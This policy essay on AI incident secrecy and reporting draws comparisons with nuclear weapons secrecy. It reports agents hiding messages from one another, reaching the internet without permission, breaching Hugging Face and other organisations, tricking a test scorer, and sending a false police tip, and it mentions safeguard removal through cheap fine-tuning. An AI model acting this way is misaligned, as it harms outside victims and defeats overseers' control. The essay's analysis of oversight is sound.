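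In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restricting open-weight models may move their use to places where it is harder to supervise, unless governments also offer a supervised alternative. He points to smugglers who got at least $160 million worth of advanced chips past American export controls in less than a year. He also cites an experiment in which researchers spent less than 20 cents to remove a model's safeguards by training it further on as few as ten examples. The method worked on a closed model as well as an open one, because the closed model's developer let customers adapt it.

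Neither example is very strong evidence against keeping weights private. Smuggling shows that buyers will evade controls on chips, but not what they would do if fewer companies published weights. A developer that keeps its weights private can also inspect the examples customers send and refuse suspicious ones, which nobody can do for a model running on a user's own computer.

Gomes is more persuasive about power. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in clusters of AI chips, and most countries cannot train an advanced model. If American and Chinese companies keep the weights of the best models to themselves, they decide which governments and researchers may use them. OpenAI already decides who may use its cyber models. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, it committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and other support. This should help some organisations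 that could not otherwise afford the models, but OpenAI still chooses which ones qualify.

As an alternative, Gomes proposes building checks into chips, so that developers could publish weights while an authority verified how people used them. He acknowledges that chips already in use lack these checks. The idea seems weakest against the removal of safeguards, which he treats as a central problem, because removing them takes so little computing power that an older chip could do it.

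### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Hatz thinks comparing AI with nuclear technology is useful even where they differ, because the comparison can show that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. One difference is that people can copy a model's weights. Soviet scientists who had a description of the plutonium bomb still had to do most of the work, whereas someone who steals a model's weights gets a finished product and needs only computers to run it. *B* is therefore higher for the weights of a dangerous model than for most nuclear documents. Guards can also check whether any plutonium is missing by counting it, but copying weights leaves the original in place.

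Private companies hold most of the secrets about AI, whereas governments held most of those about nuclear weapons. A company may call information too dangerous to publish when it mainly wants to keep it from competitors, and outsiders will find it hard to tell the difference. The US Freedom of Information Act, which Schlosser used to obtain the Goldsboro memo, does not apply to a private company's files.

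AI developers also understand the failures of their systems less well than warhead designers do. Several works reviewed by Hatz treat AI as a "black box". Warhead designers had gaps in their knowledge too, but Sandia could burn a part, see how it failed and design a better one. AI developers usually cannot trace bad behaviour to a part they could replace. Mark and Scher cite an experiment in which researchers trained models to write insecure code, and some became malicious and deceptive in unrelated conversations.

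Nobody can yet support a claim that an AI model will fail less than once in a million attempts, the kind of claim engineers try to support for warheads in accidents. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for an earlier model. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance may be much lower, because a trick that fails once will often fail again and OpenAI has other safeguards that look for misuse.

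This makes it more harmful to keep outside researchers away from AI models. With the W69, outsiders added pressure but no engineering knowledge, whereas an AI developer may not know about a fault until someone else finds it. Outside researchers can test an AI model if its developer gives them access, and much of that work doesn't require a copy of the weights.

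## Reporting AI accidents and giving outside investigators access

Outside researchers cannot help with a failure they have never heard about. A company that finds a fault in its own AI system can often say nothing, even though no law makes AI failures secret from the moment they happen, as the Atomic Energy Act does for warhead designs. In 2026 several companies discovered that their AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken into other organisations' computers. The way these break-ins became public, and the time it took, give some idea of whether AI failures stay hidden as nuclear ones did.

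### Models that stay inside the company

Internal deployment is a company's use of its own AI model before release, or without ever releasing it. Employees use such models to write software, run experiments and help build the next model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, describes internal models as the systems that AI researchers outside the company understand least. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) says that internal models often have more access and different settings than released ones, yet most legal duties begin only at release. Customers who find faults in a released model can complain in public, which often pushes the company to fix them.

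In April 2025, AI Futures Project published *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. By AGI he means an AI system at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. He argued that building AGI in secret would make people more likely to lose control of it and would concentrate power in very few hands. If a company kept its work secret, experts who might notice a flaw in its safety plans would not know there was anything to examine.

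Kokotajlo used to worry that announcing AI progress would make rivals race harder. He now thinks they will race as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will learn of the progress even if the American public isn't told. He points out that the Manhattan Project kept its work secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. That is broadly right, though a few congressional leaders knew.

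Security can also be a reason to stay silent about accidents. From a detailed account of how an agent escaped, criminals could learn which weaknesses to try, and competitors could learn what the model can do. On 6 July 2026 OpenAI privately told JFrog, a software company, about a flaw in one of JFrog's products that OpenAI's agents had exploited. Keeping such a flaw secret until users can install a fix prevents harm, so *B* is high. *B* is much lower for the bare facts that an agent left its test environment on a certain date and entered someone else's computers. Companies may want to hide those facts too, because disclosing them could lead to lawsuits.

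### How OpenAI learned about its own attack

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. According to its August technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind, and Hugging Face confirmed that two of the credentials matched ones it had already replaced. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, ten days after the intrusion began and five days after Hugging Face's announcement.

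OpenAI would probably have made the connection without that announcement, since its own systems raised the alarm. But the match was quick because Hugging Face had noticed the attack, investigated it and was willing to compare findings.

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier. In May, agents in training found a way to leave one another messages. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed this and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. An alarm on 27 June led responders to a cybersecurity test, but the staff on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal software server, and they shut it down. The leaders of incident response did not realise how significant the agents' messages were, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

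OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. This looks like Vaughan's structural secrecy, because people in one part of the company saw something that the people making decisions did not understand. Publishing more would not have solved that directly, but a rule requiring staff to report near misses might have helped, because somebody would have had to write down what happened in May and explain why it could not happen again.

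The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a law that applied only at release would not have covered it.

### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the attack. Two worked for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, and the third for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack.

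OpenAI's report described the agents as cheating by looking for the answers to their test. After only a few days of outside access, Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would not stop an agent that is trying to fool the scorer.

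The researchers took no payment from OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' actions. But they spent only six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI initially offered two days and then invited them back twice. The researchers had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers.

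OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, although the investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they noted. The narrow scope seems a bigger problem. The investigators looked mostly at 7 to 13 July and did not examine the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes, so they could not establish whether training had taught the agents to behave this way.

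METR has since called for independent investigations that would trace such behaviour to particular training runs. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Three other disclosures

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured cybersecurity tests, some as early as April (Anadolu Agency, "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests"). The company itself told the public, but more than three months after the tests had begun.

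In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme (SBS News, "OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals"). Google confirmed the same month, but only after a press report, that its Gemini model had hacked three companies (Indian Express, "Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI").

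The public first heard about one of these four events from the victim, one from a head of government, one from the developer and one from journalists. The sample is small and excludes events that never became public. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported in November that AI companies had often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. California sued OpenAI the same month. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. This is one side's claim in a lawsuit, and the total depends on what the state counts, much as the number of nuclear accidents depends on the Pentagon's definition.

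Companies can be late to report an AI accident because they haven't noticed it, as well as because they choose to stay silent. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic did not notice until late September and told the police in early October, so most of the delay came before anyone at the company knew there was something to report. The Air Force would almost certainly notice a bomber crash, but an AI company may run so many agents that it overlooks a serious accident.

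So far, AI failures have become public much faster than nuclear ones. The public waited 52 years to read Jones's memo on Goldsboro, and about six years for the files on the 2019 leak at Coulport. The AI failures probably came to light sooner mainly because the agents entered computers belonging to other people, who had their own records and no duty to keep quiet. But outsiders had no way to notice the messages agents left one another at OpenAI in May. An accident that stays inside the company could remain hidden for much longer, as faults in warheads did.

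### Which remedies are binding

Governments and companies had adopted or promised several remedies by December 2026.

| Measure | Is it binding? | What it most resembles |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | Confidential reporting, but without protection from punishment |
| European Union's AI Act | Yes | Cleared oversight by officials |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Cleared oversight, plus published safety plans |
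| Illinois's audits | From 2028 | Cleared oversight |
| Federal guidance on AI incidents | No | Confidential reporting |
| White House Accord | No | Cleared oversight by an auditor the company hires |
| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | No | Cleared oversight, with some publication |
| US-China incident channel | Apparently only a political commitment | The 1971 agreement on warning a rival about nuclear accidents |

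SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law mainly covers catastrophic harm, deaths or injuries caused by stolen model weights or a loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, and GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, notes that California officials said it did not meet the threshold. A definition that depends so much on injury will exclude many of the near misses that engineers most need to study.

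California's public records law does not apply to these reports, but from 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary each year. SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they tell the attorney general or federal authorities about a serious danger to the public, though it may not protect an employee who reports a minor near miss. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These provisions give employees a better way to raise concerns than Robert Peurifoy had, since he depended on a senator's visit to get his warning about the W69 to the energy secretary.

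New York's law sets a tighter deadline of 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Large developers must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, currently every quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California has a similar requirement. Officials could learn about dangers from these summaries before a model is released, though the companies write them.

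The deadlines in both states start when a company learns of an incident, so a company that monitors its agents poorly effectively gets more time to report. GovAI recommends specifying which records developers must keep and making it easier to trace an agent's actions to its developer. It also says the rules should cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use.

The European Union requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to its AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI notified European authorities about the Hugging Face attack, but GovAI points out that the rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share lessons with one another. The AI Office could therefore know about a fault that engineers at another company later repeat.

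Illinois will also require AI developers to undergo independent compliance audits every year from 2028, according to Tam's summary of the new rules, *United States*. A compliance auditor can find that a company broke its own safety plan, but might not assess whether the plan was any good.

### The federal government's voluntary system

No federal law yet requires AI companies to report their accidents. In October, President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy. It has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). Its head, Jay Clayton, has said it is considering mandatory reporting. The force has 120 days to make recommendations, according to *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (MeriTalk, 2026), so they are due around early February 2027.

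Three federal agencies have published voluntary guidance for handling AI incidents. Hoefer explains that the guidance counts an event as a "control incident" if an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's safeguards, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. The events at OpenAI in May and June would probably have met this definition. The guidance also covers near misses and asks companies to preserve evidence and strengthen their controls before restarting a system.

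Companies have good reasons to hesitate to send the government a frank report. Hoefer notes that an account of what engineers knew, and when, could help prevent another accident but would also help someone suing the company. In November, officials on the task force urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News, citing a Bloomberg report. GovAI also recommends testing legal protection for companies that report early.

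This is the same idea as NASA's aviation scheme, which does not protect pilots after an accident. Companies that damage someone else's property should not get broader protection than pilots do just because they reported the damage. The US National Transportation Safety Board is a better model for serious cases. It can demand evidence and publishes its findings, but it cannot punish anyone. Federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, though victims can still sue using other evidence. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted AI investigators to have access like the Board's, by law if necessary.

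Voluntary reports may also never reach the public. An agency could probably keep them confidential under the reasoning in *Critical Mass v. NRC*. Unlike nuclear plants, AI companies have no separate federal duty to report serious events. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the government's AI testing centre has stopped publishing its research, and officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office.

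The White House Accord, which six technology companies signed in September, is voluntary too. After a meeting with the signatories on 3 December, the White House said that by the end of the year each company would form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) adds that a committee of each company's board should review its compliance by 31 January 2027. These deadlines make it easier to tell whether the companies keep their promises, but they give the auditors no power if a company ignores them.

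### Evaluators inside OpenAI

Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work inside a company for weeks or months and examine its models during development. In September Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

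ITPro reports that the assessors can see some of the material OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished models. This addresses one of the main gaps in the Hugging Face investigation, where investigators could not examine training. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice if they did.

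The access is still much narrower than an employee's. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research for technical, security or commercial reasons, and chooses which employees Apollo may interview. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report copied by HeadTopics, quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, complaining that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen.

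Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme and the choice of groups but thought it did not meet Altman's pledge. That criticism seems fair. Internal messages would be particularly useful, because the warnings before the Hugging Face attack reached only some employees. An investigator who speaks only to people the company selects could easily miss such warnings.

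The American Safety Board has a legal right to the information it considers necessary, though the Energy Department has refused some of its requests. OpenAI's assessors rely only on their agreements with the company for access. But Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) states that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This protection is important because readers of a reassuring report need to know what the evaluators could not see.

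### Telling another government

An AI accident can also look like an attack by another country. AI agents can break into a foreign hospital or power company without anyone ordering it, and the victims may trace the intrusion to an American or Chinese company before that company knows what its agents did.

On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a wider dialogue on AI between the two governments, as Axios reported in "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions". A quick message, like the one India failed to send Pakistan in 2022, could help prevent a mistaken retaliation. It would not need to include the model's weights or explain how the agents got in.

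But the governments can pass on only what they know. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face attack to work out that its agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese company, the Chinese government could have asked the American government for an explanation before anyone there or at OpenAI had one.
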